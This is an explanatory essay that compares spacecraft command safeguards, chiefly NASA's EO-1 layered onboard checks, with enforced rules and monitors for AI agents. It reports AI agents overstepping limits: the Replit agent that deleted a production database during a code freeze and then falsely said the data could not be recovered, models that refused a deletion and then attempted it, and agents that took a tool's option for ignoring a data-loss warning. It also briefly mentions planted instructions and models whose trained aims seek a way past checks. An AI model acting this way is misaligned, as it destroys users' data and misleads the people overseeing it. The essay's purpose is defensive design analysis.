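# Applying spacecraft operations safeguards to AI agents, and where the analogy fails

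## How spacecraft are commanded, and what AI agents do differently

Spacecraft operations is the work of running a spacecraft after launch. The ground team decides what the spacecraft should do, sends it commands, and reads its telemetry, the measurements it sends back about its own state. The team can rarely reach the spacecraft to repair it. At planetary distances, the team cannot control it in real time either, because radio signals take minutes or hours to arrive, so software on board must make some decisions. Space agencies let that software act on its own only with four safeguards: they expand its authority in stages, check commands against fixed limits, give the spacecraft a safe state to fall back on, and require human approval for the most important steps.

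An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text) that works on a task over many steps by taking actions through software tools. An agent with the right access can take actions with serious consequences, such as deleting a database or moving money. Several safeguards now used with agents closely resemble those in spaceflight. Whether they work as well depends on why the spaceflight safeguards work, which is easiest to see by following a single command.

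### The life of a command

Suppose a geologist wants Curiosity, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2012, to drive up to a rock and examine it. *Science Operations*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, describes the routine. The request starts in a group of scientists with a shared interest, and the group's lead argues for it in the day's planning meeting. The chair steers the scientists towards agreement and decides when they cannot agree. Science and engineering both have to approve the resulting plan. A named person for each instrument then writes and validates its commands, and the chair has to verify that all of these people have finished. JPL wanted the whole routine to fit into eight hours.

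Rover teams plan only a little ahead because each day's plan depends on what the rover found the day before. Teams on other missions plan much further ahead. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts Curiosity, whose detailed plans cover one to three Martian days, with the Cassini mission to Saturn. Cassini's team planned the trajectory ten years before the main mission and drafted the commands two years before it. Final revisions began about 20 weeks before the spacecraft carried the commands out.

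The planners now turn the geologist's drive into a command sequence, an ordered set of instructions that the rover will carry out later. A sequence for a complex activity on Perseverance, the rover that landed in 2021, can run to thousands of lines (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022, *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*). Planners usually sketch the drive in a graphical tool rather than type the commands by hand, and the tool expands the sketch into blocks of commands from a library of templates. When a developer proposes a change to one template, tests run across the entire library, because a small edit can alter the output elsewhere.

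Constraint checks come next. They automatically test a proposed action against fixed limits before it happens. *Command Errors*, an undated guide for developers of ground software, lists the simplest checks: whether the command exists, whether it has the right number of arguments, whether those arguments are of the right type and within the allowed range, and whether the mission has approved the command for use. Rules of the form "never do X in condition Y" are harder to check because software can detect X immediately but may be unable to tell whether Y holds. For these rules, the guide recommends a third result besides pass and fail, so that another part of the ground system follows up.

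Many such conditions come from flight rules, the written limits on what a spacecraft may be told to do and when. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) reprints several that governed the Space Shuttle's docking with the International Space Station. One sets the angles two of the station's solar arrays should be at before the Shuttle comes within 400 feet, because exhaust from the Shuttle's thrusters could overload the arrays. It allows a tolerance of five degrees if an array will not move fully into place. Rules like this begin with a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong and write a report. They then use the report to develop a rule, a procedure or crew training.

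Checks can also tire operators. When a mistake could end the mission, designers prefer a check that raises too many alarms to one that misses a real error, so operators spend much of their time dismissing false alarms. *Command Errors* gives an example from Curiosity. Before an upgrade of the rover's software, operators saw false warnings that their sequences were for the wrong version, and after the upgrade the same warnings were correct.

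No fixed set of checks can establish that a sequence does what its author meant, so the team first tests it on a simulator, a software or hardware copy of the system. Perseverance's planners simulate each drive on a three-dimensional model of the terrain, built from the rover's stereo images and orbital images. Some tests use the real flight software on a computer on Earth, or a duplicate of the flight hardware.

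After the sequence is reviewed and approved, the ground team sends it to the spacecraft. Perseverance typically receives at most one such uplink per Martian day. Ground teams can also send commands for nearly immediate execution, but NASA's *Chapter 15*, part of an introduction to spaceflight, treats this as riskier because these commands haven't gone through the long debate, testing and simulation that a planned sequence has. Someone may pick the wrong file from a list of similar names, or make a typing error that nobody catches.

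The spacecraft then carries out its instructions, and the ground team reads the telemetry. While an antenna is tracking the spacecraft, at least one controller is usually on duty, comparing the incoming data with a list of expected events. If the signal drops out, the controller checks the list for a planned turn that would explain it. If nothing explains it, the controller follows a response plan the project has already approved, which usually means phoning the relevant specialists at any hour.

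This last comparison is easy only because the sequence is fixed. As Castano and colleagues explain, a known list of timed commands and a good model of the spacecraft together predict its state very accurately, so a match between prediction and measurement is strong evidence that all went well. The evidence is weaker when software on board schedules the activities, because a slight difference in battery charge may lead the software to choose completely different but still correct actions. The software can also hide a failing component by planning around it, so operators have to look for problems that the results no longer show.

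### The four safeguards

Staged authority means giving software more authority only after it has performed well with less. Perseverance's team introduced the rover's self-driving functions through "first-time activities", in which the rover tried a new function under tight safety limits while recording extra data. In the earliest trials of two of these functions, the software ran but the rover did not act on its results. Engineers compared each trial's outcome with tests on Earth before releasing the function for general use.

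Constraint checks, the second safeguard, apply to individual actions. They stop a command that breaks a limit before it takes effect, regardless of who or what proposed it. JPL's *Design Principles* (2025) requires protection against incorrect commands and against correct ones that arrive at a dangerous moment.

Spacecraft retreat to a safe state using fault protection, onboard software that checks for dangerous conditions and responds with prepared actions. On the EO-1 satellite, for instance, one monitor started shutting off equipment when the battery fell below 70 percent charge. The usual last resort is safe mode, a minimal state in which the spacecraft maintains power, temperature and radio contact while it waits for the ground team. Engineers call entering this mode "safing".

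Sign-off means that a named person must approve an action before it goes ahead. That person can make mistakes, so space agencies add other safeguards. JPL calls for at least two independent commands or actions before anything irreversible and mission-critical begins. For crewed vehicles, NASA's *HR-34* recommends asking operators to confirm their intent, then having the system check that its current state allows the action.

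### What an AI agent does

An AI agent does not work from a command sequence. At each step, the model receives a text containing its general instructions, the user's task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. It calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is. The surrounding software picks a fragment, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The resulting output may contain a tool call, which is a request for the software to carry out one action, such as running a command or sending a message. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, which the model receives at the next step.

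An agent asked to find out why a website is slow might read a log file, query a database, edit some code based on the results, and restart the server. Nobody writes these steps in advance. The agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one, and a second run of the same task could go differently. The agent may write a plan first, but nothing in the basic loop makes it follow the plan.

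The closest thing in spaceflight to an AI agent is the onboard scheduler, which also chooses its next action based on the current state. But a scheduler arranges activities that its engineers have defined and modelled, while an agent's tool call can contain a program the model has just written. The same model may also run in thousands of places at once, on unrelated tasks, with files and websites its developers have never seen.

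### Conditions for a transfer

A spacecraft safeguard works for AI agents only if the conditions it relies on also hold for the agents. Seven of these conditions matter here.

1. A finite set of commands. Every spacecraft has a dictionary of commands, and engineers can go through it asking when each entry would do harm. JPL discourages routine commands that write directly into a spacecraft's memory, because an error with direct memory changes ended the Mars Global Surveyor mission. With an agent, one has to ask how much a single tool call can do.

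2. A good predictive model. A simulated drive is informative only if the simulated rover slips and tilts roughly as the real one does, and JPL requires missions to keep validating and updating their models after launch. An agent's surroundings include other people's software, and other people. Can anything predict how they will respond to an action?

3. A safe state to retreat to. JPL spells out what "safe" means at the end of a launch: power to spare, stable temperature and orientation, fuel in reserve, and a signal on its way to Earth. In safe mode a spacecraft typically has to be able to wait about 14 days. Even spacecraft have moments without such a refuge. A probe braking into orbit around a planet gets one attempt, so there JPL wants fault protection to complete the manoeuvre. For an agent the matter turns on what a half-finished task leaves behind.

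4. Time to review. A rover that receives commands once a day loses little while people spend eight hours checking them. An agent can make a tool call every few seconds, and a person who has to approve each one sets the pace of the whole task.

5. Software that stays the same while it earns trust. A good record is evidence about the version that earned it. When a mission updates its flight software, JPL requires the same rigour of review and testing as before launch. Developers may replace the model inside an agent, and users may change its instructions or tools, from one task to the next.

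6. An owner who bears the loss. If a bad command destroys a rover, the loss falls mainly on the organisation that approved the command. That gives it reason to be careful, and at JPL a standard waiver of a design requirement takes the approval of nine officials or offices. Spacecraft can hurt outsiders as well, through debris or re-entry, and JPL has separate rules for those cases. Who pays when an agent's action goes wrong may be the user, the developer, or someone who never agreed to any of it.

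7. Faults that are not deliberate. JPL asks fault protection to handle any credible single fault, and several faults if they occur at different times in independent parts of the spacecraft. It makes no explicit provision for independent faults that strike together, because chance so seldom produces them. An attacker can produce them on purpose. Agents read pages and messages that strangers wrote, and a stranger can plant instructions there in the hope that the model will follow them. The model may also have picked up aims in training that differ from its task, in which case the source of the trouble could be looking for a way past the checks.

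## The EO-1 satellite: four layers of checks on an onboard planner

Earth Observing One (EO-1) was a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth's surface from low orbit. After its launch in November 2000, a ground team chose its targets and prepared its commands one to two weeks ahead, which was too slow for eruptions and floods. In 2003 JPL's Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment began testing onboard software that could analyse an image, detect such an event and schedule another picture without waiting for the ground team. Its developers described the software as an agent, although it contained no language model.

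The mission had cost over $100 million, and the satellite was in contact with the ground only five to eight times a day, for about ten minutes each time. Between contacts, nobody could correct the software. The team could tolerate a missed image but not a danger to the satellite (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004, *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*), which helps explain why the checks tend to cancel work when something looks wrong.

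### From a picture to a command

Suppose EO-1 has just photographed Mount Etna. The science software counts the hot pixels in the infrared part of the image and compares the count with one from an earlier image. If the difference suggests fresh lava, the software requests another image of the volcano.

The request goes to a planner called CASPER, which uses a model of the satellite that covers each instrument's modes, the space left on the data recorder, and what every activity requires and changes. An extra image may conflict with the existing schedule, for example by overlapping with a transmission to the ground or overfilling the recorder. CASPER lists the conflicts, selects one, and works out several changes that might remove it. It applies one of these changes, checks for new conflicts, and repeats until none remain. This took tens of minutes because the software could use only about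 4 million instructions per second, when a typical desktop computer ran 2,000 to 3,000 million.

The ground team still calculated when the satellite would pass over each target and uploaded the results as a table. It also still managed the spinning wheels that turn the satellite, which was unusually complicated because EO-1 had three instead of four.

CASPER schedules activities such as taking an image, each of which may need tens or hundreds of commands. A second program, SCL, expands the activities into commands and sends them. Engineers call this kind of program an executive. SCL works on a scale of seconds, using telemetry that arrives four times a second.

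*Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, describes how SCL checks a command at three points. Before sending the command, SCL confirms that the satellite is in the required state. Afterwards it confirms that the command arrived, and once enough time has passed, it checks for the expected effect. If the satellite isn't ready, SCL can wait for a while, and if an important command fails, SCL can resend it. If a command keeps failing, its effect never appears in SCL's record of the satellite's state, and CASPER may then replan. Like the rule checks on language-model agents, SCL sits between the software that chooses an action and the system that carries it out.

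All of SCL's commands passed through one component, the Autonomy Flight Software Bridge, which translated them into a form the satellite's own flight software accepted. Operators could order the bridge to stop passing commands on, which cut off the planner because it had no other route to the satellite. They could also use the bridge to shut down part or all of the new software. But they could send these orders only during a contact, so for most of the day the satellite depended on the layer underneath.

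That layer was the flight software that had run EO-1 since launch. It handled commands from SCL exactly as it handled live commands from the ground, and it could reject a dangerous command from any source. For instance, its fault protection would abort a manoeuvre that was about to point the instruments at the sun. If the satellite was using too much power, fault protection would switch off the instruments and turn the solar panels towards the sun. The engineers knew it was not foolproof, so they tried never to rely on it.

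They also ran the planner and executive on the data recorder's processor, separate from the main processor that ran the satellite. This separation helped in early 2005, when a new image-analysis routine wrote its results into memory that CASPER was using. CASPER crashed and the recorder's processor restarted, but the only effect on the satellite was a return to its normal control.

### One hazard at each layer

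EO-1's Hyperion instrument records each scene in many narrow wavelength bands. It can overheat, so mission rules let it stay on for no more than 19 minutes. An image usually takes about eight seconds, so the likely danger is an "off" command that is missing or fails. Tran and colleagues list a safeguard against this at each of four layers: the ground team's procedures, the planner, the executive and the flight software.

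| Layer | Safeguard | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Ground procedures | Find the "off" command that follows each "on" command, and verify that the gap is within the limit | The list of commands |
| CASPER | Build each imaging activity with an "on" step and an "off" step that are close enough together | The planned schedule |
| SCL | Time how long the instrument has been on, and send an "off" command if it has been too long | Telemetry |
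| Flight software | Shut the instrument down if it has been on too long | The state of the satellite |

The layers can catch different failures. The ground procedures and CASPER both examine a plan, so they can catch a missing "off" command but not a command that fails to take effect. SCL's timer covers that case. If SCL crashes, the flight software is still running on the other processor. Fault protection also monitors Hyperion's temperature directly, so it can shut the instrument down even if the time limit is wrong.

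*Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues) says that the team repeated safety constraints at every layer where feasible. But the layers were not fully independent. Cichy and colleagues explain that a program generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. This kept the two consistent, but a wrong constraint in CASPER could become a wrong check in SCL.

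In the paper's example, the text and code comments say that Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration, but CASPER's constraint and the check generated from it both require the cover to be closed. This may only be a slip in the paper, but a check copied from the constraint could not have exposed a mistake in it.

Testing had the same weakness. On the faster simulators, the program that evaluated each test took its limits from CASPER's model. The team therefore wrote a separate safety monitor without using either model. It read only the software's output commands and compared them with the constraints from the safety reviews.

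### How the team found the constraints

The new checks could only be as good as the list of constraints they enforced. JPL's engineers began with reports of past observations, which showed the steps in taking an image, such as calibrating the instruments before and after. They took limits such as the 19 minutes from the mission's operations document, and the timing between activities from the ground team's spreadsheets. They also studied the list of fault-protection monitors, reasoning that no acceptable activity should set one off.

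Documents can leave out things that experienced operators do routinely. To find such gaps, the engineers gave CASPER requests that the ground team had already handled, and compared its command sequence with the one the team had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the model might lack a constraint on one of them. The engineers also replayed the telemetry from the original observation and compared the exact timing of each change in the satellite's state. The two agreed only after several rounds of corrections.

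Engineers and operators who had worked with EO-1 for three years then went through the models in table-top reviews, looking for wrong values and assumptions. Finally, experts on each subsystem, such as power, navigation and the recorder, studied the commands the new software could issue and listed the ways these could harm the satellite. For each hazard, the team considered a safeguard at all four layers and built every one that took only reasonable effort. This analysis produced the safeguards for Hyperion.

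All this was possible because people had already flown EO-1 for years. A new satellite would have had no past sequences to compare with. Even on EO-1, the documents turned out to be incomplete. In November 2003, during an early test, the data recorder switched off near the end of an observation. According to Chien and colleagues, the ground simulator had shown the recorder's processor at 80 percent of capacity at that point, but in flight it had reached 100 percent. As a result, a routine memory check got no processor time for more than eight seconds, which triggered a fault response that cut the power.

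The fault response was undocumented, and the engineers found it only by reading the code. By then two and a half weeks had passed. The team had already agreed to resume the flight tests after three weeks, even without an explanation. Once the team knew the cause, it changed the response so the software would record an error and leave the recorder on.

The team could not rely on testing to find every such gap. Cichy and colleagues calculate that 36 parameters with just two values each give over 68 billion combinations, and a single test took a few hours on average. Instead of testing every combination, the team started from a normal week of operations and varied it, first within the expected range and then beyond it. In the first six months, the team ran more than six simulated years of operations. But the ground simulators lacked real instruments and a real radio transceiver, which later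 caused problems.

The team also extended the software's authority gradually, as the Perseverance team later did on Mars. In March 2003 the software only detected clouds in images. In July it carried out plans that CASPER had made on the ground, and in January 2004 it planned on board and took its first science image.

### Four anomalies in flight

Tran and colleagues describe four occasions when the software did something its operators had not expected. In the first, on 1 April 2004, EO-1 was supposed to photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, extract certain wavelengths from the recording, and run two programs on the result. One would identify ice, snow, water and land immediately, and the other would look for clouds an hour later. The extraction succeeded, but a bug in how the flight software handled time caused SCL's completion check to time out, so SCL treated the extraction as a failure.

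CASPER had already committed to the first program and could no longer withdraw it. SCL blocked that program because the extraction it depended on had apparently failed. CASPER still had time to remove the second program from the schedule. No image analysis took place, and the whole test was lost. Tran and colleagues suggest checking several records before concluding that a step has failed.

The next anomaly, in July 2004, came from a wrong constraint. (Tran and colleagues date it to the 15th, and NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* dates it to the 14th.) EO-1 was due to send its stored images to the ground and then clear the recorder. SCL's model required the transceiver's voltage and current to be at the correct level before the transceiver could be switched on. Those readings are meaningful only once the transceiver is on, so the condition could not be met.

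Testing had missed the error because the simulator had no transceiver and always showed readings as if one were already on. The error caused SCL to block the transmission. SCL also blocked the command to clear the recorder, because the images had not been sent. The operators noticed the warnings, started the transmission by hand and received all the data. Afterwards the team deleted the constraint.

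The problem on 31 January 2005 arose because operators had held an unscheduled contact with EO-1 and switched the transceiver on manually, without going through CASPER. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to change only from off to on or from on to off. The next scheduled contact began with an "on" command, which conflicted with the transceiver already being on, so CASPER deleted the contact.

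The conflict was gone a few minutes later because the operators had switched the transceiver off again. But CASPER did not restore the contact, since adding an activity so close to its start time was itself risky. The team removed this constraint as well, after deciding that doing so would not endanger the satellite. The team had also begun work on a planner that would wait before resolving a conflict in case it disappeared, but this planner was still experimental and never flew on EO-1.

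The anomaly of 26 February 2005 was the mildest. After EO-1 photographed an area in Peru, SCL sent a command to close the cover of its other main instrument, the Advanced Land Imager. The cover closed, but the processor was so busy that SCL did not register the change in time and sent the command again. The repeat did no harm, and the satellite lost no work. Tran and colleagues were still investigating the heavy load when they wrote the paper. They recommend comparing two readings where an instrument has them. Hyperion's covers, for example, report both whether they are open and how far.

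In both April 2004 and February 2005, the software recorded a successful action as a failure. In July 2004 the model was wrong, and in January 2005 it did not account for people operating the satellite directly. Each time, the software responded by blocking, deleting or repeating something. The satellite stayed safe, but the errors led to a failed test, a late transmission and a missed contact.

These cases are weaker evidence for the checks than they may seem, because none involved a real threat to the satellite. They do show that when the checks failed, they usually failed in the safer direction. The block on clearing the recorder did protect images that nobody had received, which EO-1 could otherwise have erased.

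### When the constraints themselves were wrong

By July 2005 the team had counted about 25 anomalies. Many were minor, but four had caused the mission to lose images. According to NASA JPL's validation report, errors in the model of the satellite were the most common type, and anomalies were generally more frequent after a new version of the software was uploaded.

An overly strict constraint stops work, so somebody investigates, but a missing one may go unnoticed until something fails. Every image on EO-1's recorder, for instance, needed its own file number, but the team had left this rule out of the onboard planner because it would have made the software larger and riskier. In December 2004 the planners on the ground gave two consecutive images the same number, and the recorder could not store the second. The team then added a check for duplicates to the ground software that prepared CASPER's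 daily instructions.

A correct constraint can also fail if the information behind it is out of date. SCL had a rule against stopping the recorder while the instruments were collecting data. On 11 August 2004, the command to stop the recorder came too soon after the command to stop the instruments. SCL's record of the instruments' state had not yet been updated, and the recorder command passed the check a couple of seconds early. The engineers fixed this by scheduling the recorder command later, to give the instruments time to stop.

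Telemetry did not always reach SCL quickly enough, so the team left out several checks on commands whose timing was critical. According to the validation report, SCL sent these commands much as an ordinary command sequence would. The flight software still protected the satellite, but these commands had fewer layers of checks than the design suggests.

The planner's way of resolving conflicts caused the largest loss of images. On 21 February 2005, while trying to separate two overlapping observations, CASPER left the satellite in an unusual state that it could not correct. This state conflicted with every later observation, so CASPER kept deleting them. The operators noticed that no new pictures were arriving and switched the software off, but eleven images had already been lost. The engineers considered adding a module to detect when the satellite had been in an unusual state for too long,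 but decided that this would change too much of the system and corrected the scheduling method instead.

A similar problem appeared on 19 June 2005, and this time SCL repaired it. While separating two overlapping observations, CASPER had scheduled a command to open the instrument covers without the one to close them. CASPER again began deleting later images, but a command to turn the satellite back towards the Earth remained in the schedule. Turning with the covers open can expose the instruments to the sun, so SCL had a rule that the covers must be closed first. SCL found them open, closed them, then allowed the turn. This returned the satellite to a normal state, so CASPER could schedule images again. This is the clearest case in the report of one layer correcting a potentially harmful mistake by the layer above it.

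### Operation until 2017

The software was an experiment, and the team had not meant it to run the satellite full time, but by January 2005 it was doing so. According to the validation report, it saved about $1 million a year, half of the reduction in EO-1's annual operating costs from $3.6 million to $1.6 million. Chien and colleagues observed that some of the software's developers became more cautious as operations continued, while members of the flight team were often more willing than those developers to try new things with it.

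The software continued to operate EO-1 until the satellite ran out of fuel. According to NASA's *The Little Satellite That Could*, the satellite was powered down on 30 March 2017, more than 13 years after the software took its first science image. A NASA JPL project page lists final totals of 67,104 images and 61,325 ground contacts. Most of the images did not come from decisions made on board. The software ran 1,470 science scenarios, in which it analysed an image to decide what to do next, and 257 produced a positive result.

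NASA JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* reports that the software issued about 3 million commands in all. The planning system controlled all the satellite's activities except manoeuvres and the engine burns that changed its orbit.

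## Rules enforced on software agents: the Replit deletion and AgentSpec

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live database that holds an application's real data, while under instructions not to change anything. The database contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had spent about 100 hours "vibe coding" an application, describing what he wanted in ordinary language while the agent wrote and ran the code.

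Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) reconstructs the incident. The project's instruction file included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". At 4:26 a.m., after some database queries had returned nothing, the agent ran `npm run db:push`, which removed every table.

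The agent then told Lemkin he could not get the data back. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Masad also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

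The cause of the deletion is less certain than the deletion itself. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes a chat in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". But the agent wrote this afterwards, when Lemkin asked for an explanation, and a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Lemkin is also widely reported to have warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but reports differ on what the warnings were about. SaaStr connects them to the freeze, while The Register seems to connect them to a database the agent had filled with 4,000 fictional people.

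### An instruction and an enforced rule

Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the model's input. Such an instruction makes forbidden commands less likely, but the surrounding software did not check commands against it before running them. On 20 July Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that tools like Replit offered no way to enforce one.

A model may refuse a request and then try to carry it out. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven models access to files and a Python interpreter. One task asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run the agent wrote that this would be unethical and illegal, then read the patient file several times and tried to run code to remove the record. Several models behaved similarly. The experiment had only four tasks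 and its models date from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents do this.

An enforced rule is a constraint checked by software outside the model, so it applies whatever the model writes. On EO-1, the executive and the flight software checked the planner's output in this way. Within days of the incident, Replit began enforcing a rule of this kind by giving each application separate development and production databases and restricting the agent to the development database.

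### How an AgentSpec rule works

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing enforced rules. Each rule has a name, a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as the agent being about to act, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task. The check is a list of conditions, and the enforcement is the response if all of them are true.

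AgentSpec can respond by ending the run, asking the user whether to proceed, carrying out an action that the rule's author prepared, or telling the model which rule it is about to break and having it propose something else. The last response gives less protection than the others because it returns the decision to the model. In the paper's introductory example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user.

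The developers built AgentSpec on LangChain, a common framework for agents. AgentSpec interrupts the agent's loop before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. Each condition is a short Python function that receives the user's request and the record of the run so far, and returns true or false.

A rule that would have stopped the Replit deletion could read as follows:

- Trigger: the agent is about to run a shell command or a database statement.
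- Check: a freeze is in force, and the command is not on a list of commands that only read data.
- Enforcement: end the run without carrying out the command.

This rule works because it uses a list of permitted commands. A rule that searched for destructive words such as `DROP`, the database instruction that deletes a table, would miss `npm run db:push` because the command doesn't contain that word. Tianzhou explains that the command is a wrapper that issues the `DROP` instructions itself. The freeze setting would also have to be stored where the agent could not edit it.

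Compiling the list takes care, because a command that sounds harmless may do damage. Lemkin found that Replit could not guarantee that even a unit test, which checks a small piece of code, would leave a database intact. The list would therefore have to leave out the test command, so the agent could not test its work during a freeze.

Outside a freeze, a rule this strict would stop nearly all useful work. A narrower rule that blocked only changes to the production database would not have helped in July 2025, because Lemkin's application used a single database for development and live data. The rule would have blocked every change to the database's structure, including the ones he wanted. Replit had to put development and live data in separate databases before any rule could treat them differently.

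### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a robotic arm and drive a car. They first wrote the rules by hand, then had OpenAI's o1 model write them.

| Agent | Risky scenarios | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | Flagged 87.26% of risky code |
| Robotic arm | 250 | Stopped every hazardous task | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
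| Driving | 8 | Kept the car within the law in all 8 | Kept it within the law in 5 |

The code scenarios covered 25 kinds of risk, with 30 requests for each. The paper's headline figure is that AgentSpec caught over 90 percent of unsafe code, but the rules flagged only 333 of 422 programs, or 79 percent. Much of the difference comes from two kinds of risk for which the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those programs, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91 percent. Most of the remaining misses involved side channels, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run. Human reviewers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

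These results provide almost no evidence about how well rules prevent deletion, because the agent refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files and the rule against it never had to stop one. The developers also based their rules on the test set's descriptions of the risks. The tests therefore measure how well rules catch dangers that somebody has already listed, and for EO-1, compiling that list was a large part of the work.

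The robot results are stronger. Without rules, the agent completed as many as 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with rules it completed none. The rules lowered its success rate on safe tasks only slightly, from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. One rule covered 96 scenarios by allowing the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. Rules like this work because the robot's actions have names, such as "pick", "open" and "pour", that a rule can refer to directly.

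In the driving tests, the rules adjusted settings such as following distance. Eight scenarios are too few to show much about driving in general.

Checking the rules took less than three milliseconds on average, while a code task took about 25 seconds. Automatic checks can therefore keep up with an agent, but the agent still has to wait when a rule requires the user's input.

OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since surpassed, wrote rules that were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad. For the code and robot agents, it was given a tenth of the scenarios as examples, and its rules were tested on the rest. Its rules for protecting important configuration files sometimes listed only the files in the examples. Its rule about heating objects on a stove didn't cover a kettle full of wine. Its rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, which would also have stopped the robot from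 watering a plant.

For the robot, nearly everything the rules blocked was dangerous (95.56 percent precision), but they missed almost three in ten dangerous cases (70.96 percent recall). The paper also reports that the rules stopped 95.56 percent of risky cases, which does not fit that recall. The missed cases are more worrying than the wrongly blocked ones because, as on EO-1, a gap in the rules can go unnoticed until something fails.

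### Monitoring an action after it starts

A check made before an action cannot catch everything that goes wrong during it. A robot with permission to carry a cup across a room may meet a person on the way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for agents with physical bodies that keeps checking during an action. The paper cites fault detection and recovery in space robotics as a source for the recovery part of the design.

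The agent in this system can instruct the robot only by choosing from "capability packages", each of which contains one skill or procedure. Each package lists the conditions it needs, its expected result, the permissions it requires, its risk level, how to undo it, and when the agent may use it, for instance only in simulation or only with a person's approval.

When the agent requests a package, one component decides whether to admit the request. A second compares the request with the current policy and can allow, modify or deny it, or refer it to a person. While the action runs, a monitor checks for violations and can pause or stop the action, start a recovery procedure, or hand control to a person.

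In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the system blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. Other systems that check actions before they start did equally well. But when conditions changed during an action, 22.2 percent of unsafe actions continued with the new system, compared with 100 percent without it. Recovery succeeded in 90.7 percent of cases.

The monitor detected 61.3 percent of violations during execution, largely because Qin and colleagues preset its probability of noticing a violation in each environment, and these probabilities averaged 60 percent. One would expect a slightly higher result because the monitor gets another chance if a violation continues. The simulation can show what a monitor of a given quality would achieve, but not whether anyone can build one that good for a real robot.

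The paper also proves that no request can reach the robot without passing both checks. The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only through this system. EO-1's software bridge met the same condition. The proof does not show that the rules allow and block the right requests.

### One effect, many routes

A coding agent with a shell, a program that runs typed commands, can usually cause the same effect in several ways, so a rule that blocks only one of them leaves the others open. To delete a table, for example, the agent could use a database statement, a tool like `db:push`, or a script it has just written. It might also delete the files where the database is stored, or delete the database through the hosting company's website.

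Engineers can check a spacecraft's command dictionary entry by entry, but a shell has no equivalent because any shell command can start a program and the agent can write a new program at any time.

Better analysis of those programs cannot fully solve this, because no checker can determine, for every possible program, whether running it will delete a file. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can decide whether a program will ever stop. To be safe, a checker can refuse every program it cannot analyse, but it will then refuse many harmless ones. The code rules in AgentSpec use much simpler checks. One checks for a web address outside an approved list and for an instruction that outputs the page's contents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate.

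It helps to check an agent's actions closer to where they take effect. Whichever tool or script an agent uses to delete a table, the database normally receives an SQL statement. Tianzhou, whose company Bytebase sells controls of this kind, recommends rejecting any `DROP` statement at that point, along with any `DELETE` that does not specify which rows to remove. It is simpler to give the agent a database account without permission to make changes. The database then rejects the statement regardless of who wrote it, as EO-1's flight software did with dangerous commands.

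This protects the tables better than it protects their contents. An agent that corrects customer records needs permission to change them, so it could overwrite every record with invented data using a kind of statement the rules allow. It could also delete every row with a `DELETE` whose condition happens to be true for all of them.

Whether a command is harmful also depends on facts outside the command. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes an agent that dropped 87 tables while handling a request about one field. The project's settings pointed at the production database, and the tool did not check for this. The same command would have been acceptable on a test copy. Prisma adds that when its tool stopped to warn about data loss, the error message included the option for ignoring the warning, and agents tended to use that option.

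Spacecraft rules can depend on outside conditions too, and EO-1's executive once checked such a rule against outdated information. But engineers knew which condition mattered and could measure it with telemetry. Software can look up which database a command will reach if someone thought to add that check. It is much harder to look up whether a customer still needs a file, or whether the "Bob" in a payment request is the user's son or a new colleague.

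### The cost of narrow tools

Developers can replace an agent's shell with a short list of tools, each with a limited effect, such as looking up one order or issuing a refund below a fixed amount. Engineers can then examine every tool as they would a spacecraft command. The robot tests support this approach, since a few rules about named actions covered many hazards. Capability packages apply the same idea.

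The number of tools matters less than what each one can do. A single tool that runs any Python program or accepts any SQL statement brings back the whole problem. A refund tool with a fixed limit per call can also do a lot of damage if the agent may call it thousands of times, so limits have to cover totals as well as single calls.

An agent that answers questions about orders may lose little if it is limited to a short list of actions. A coding agent loses much more, because its work includes installing packages, running unfamiliar programs and testing code it has just written. Its developers cannot define all of these actions in advance, and users choose a general agent largely so that they don't have to define them either. The robot tests showed a small loss on safe tasks, but that robot had a fixed list of actions from the start, so the result doesn't measure how much a coding agent would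 lose. Wang and colleagues did not test a coding agent that had only narrow tools.

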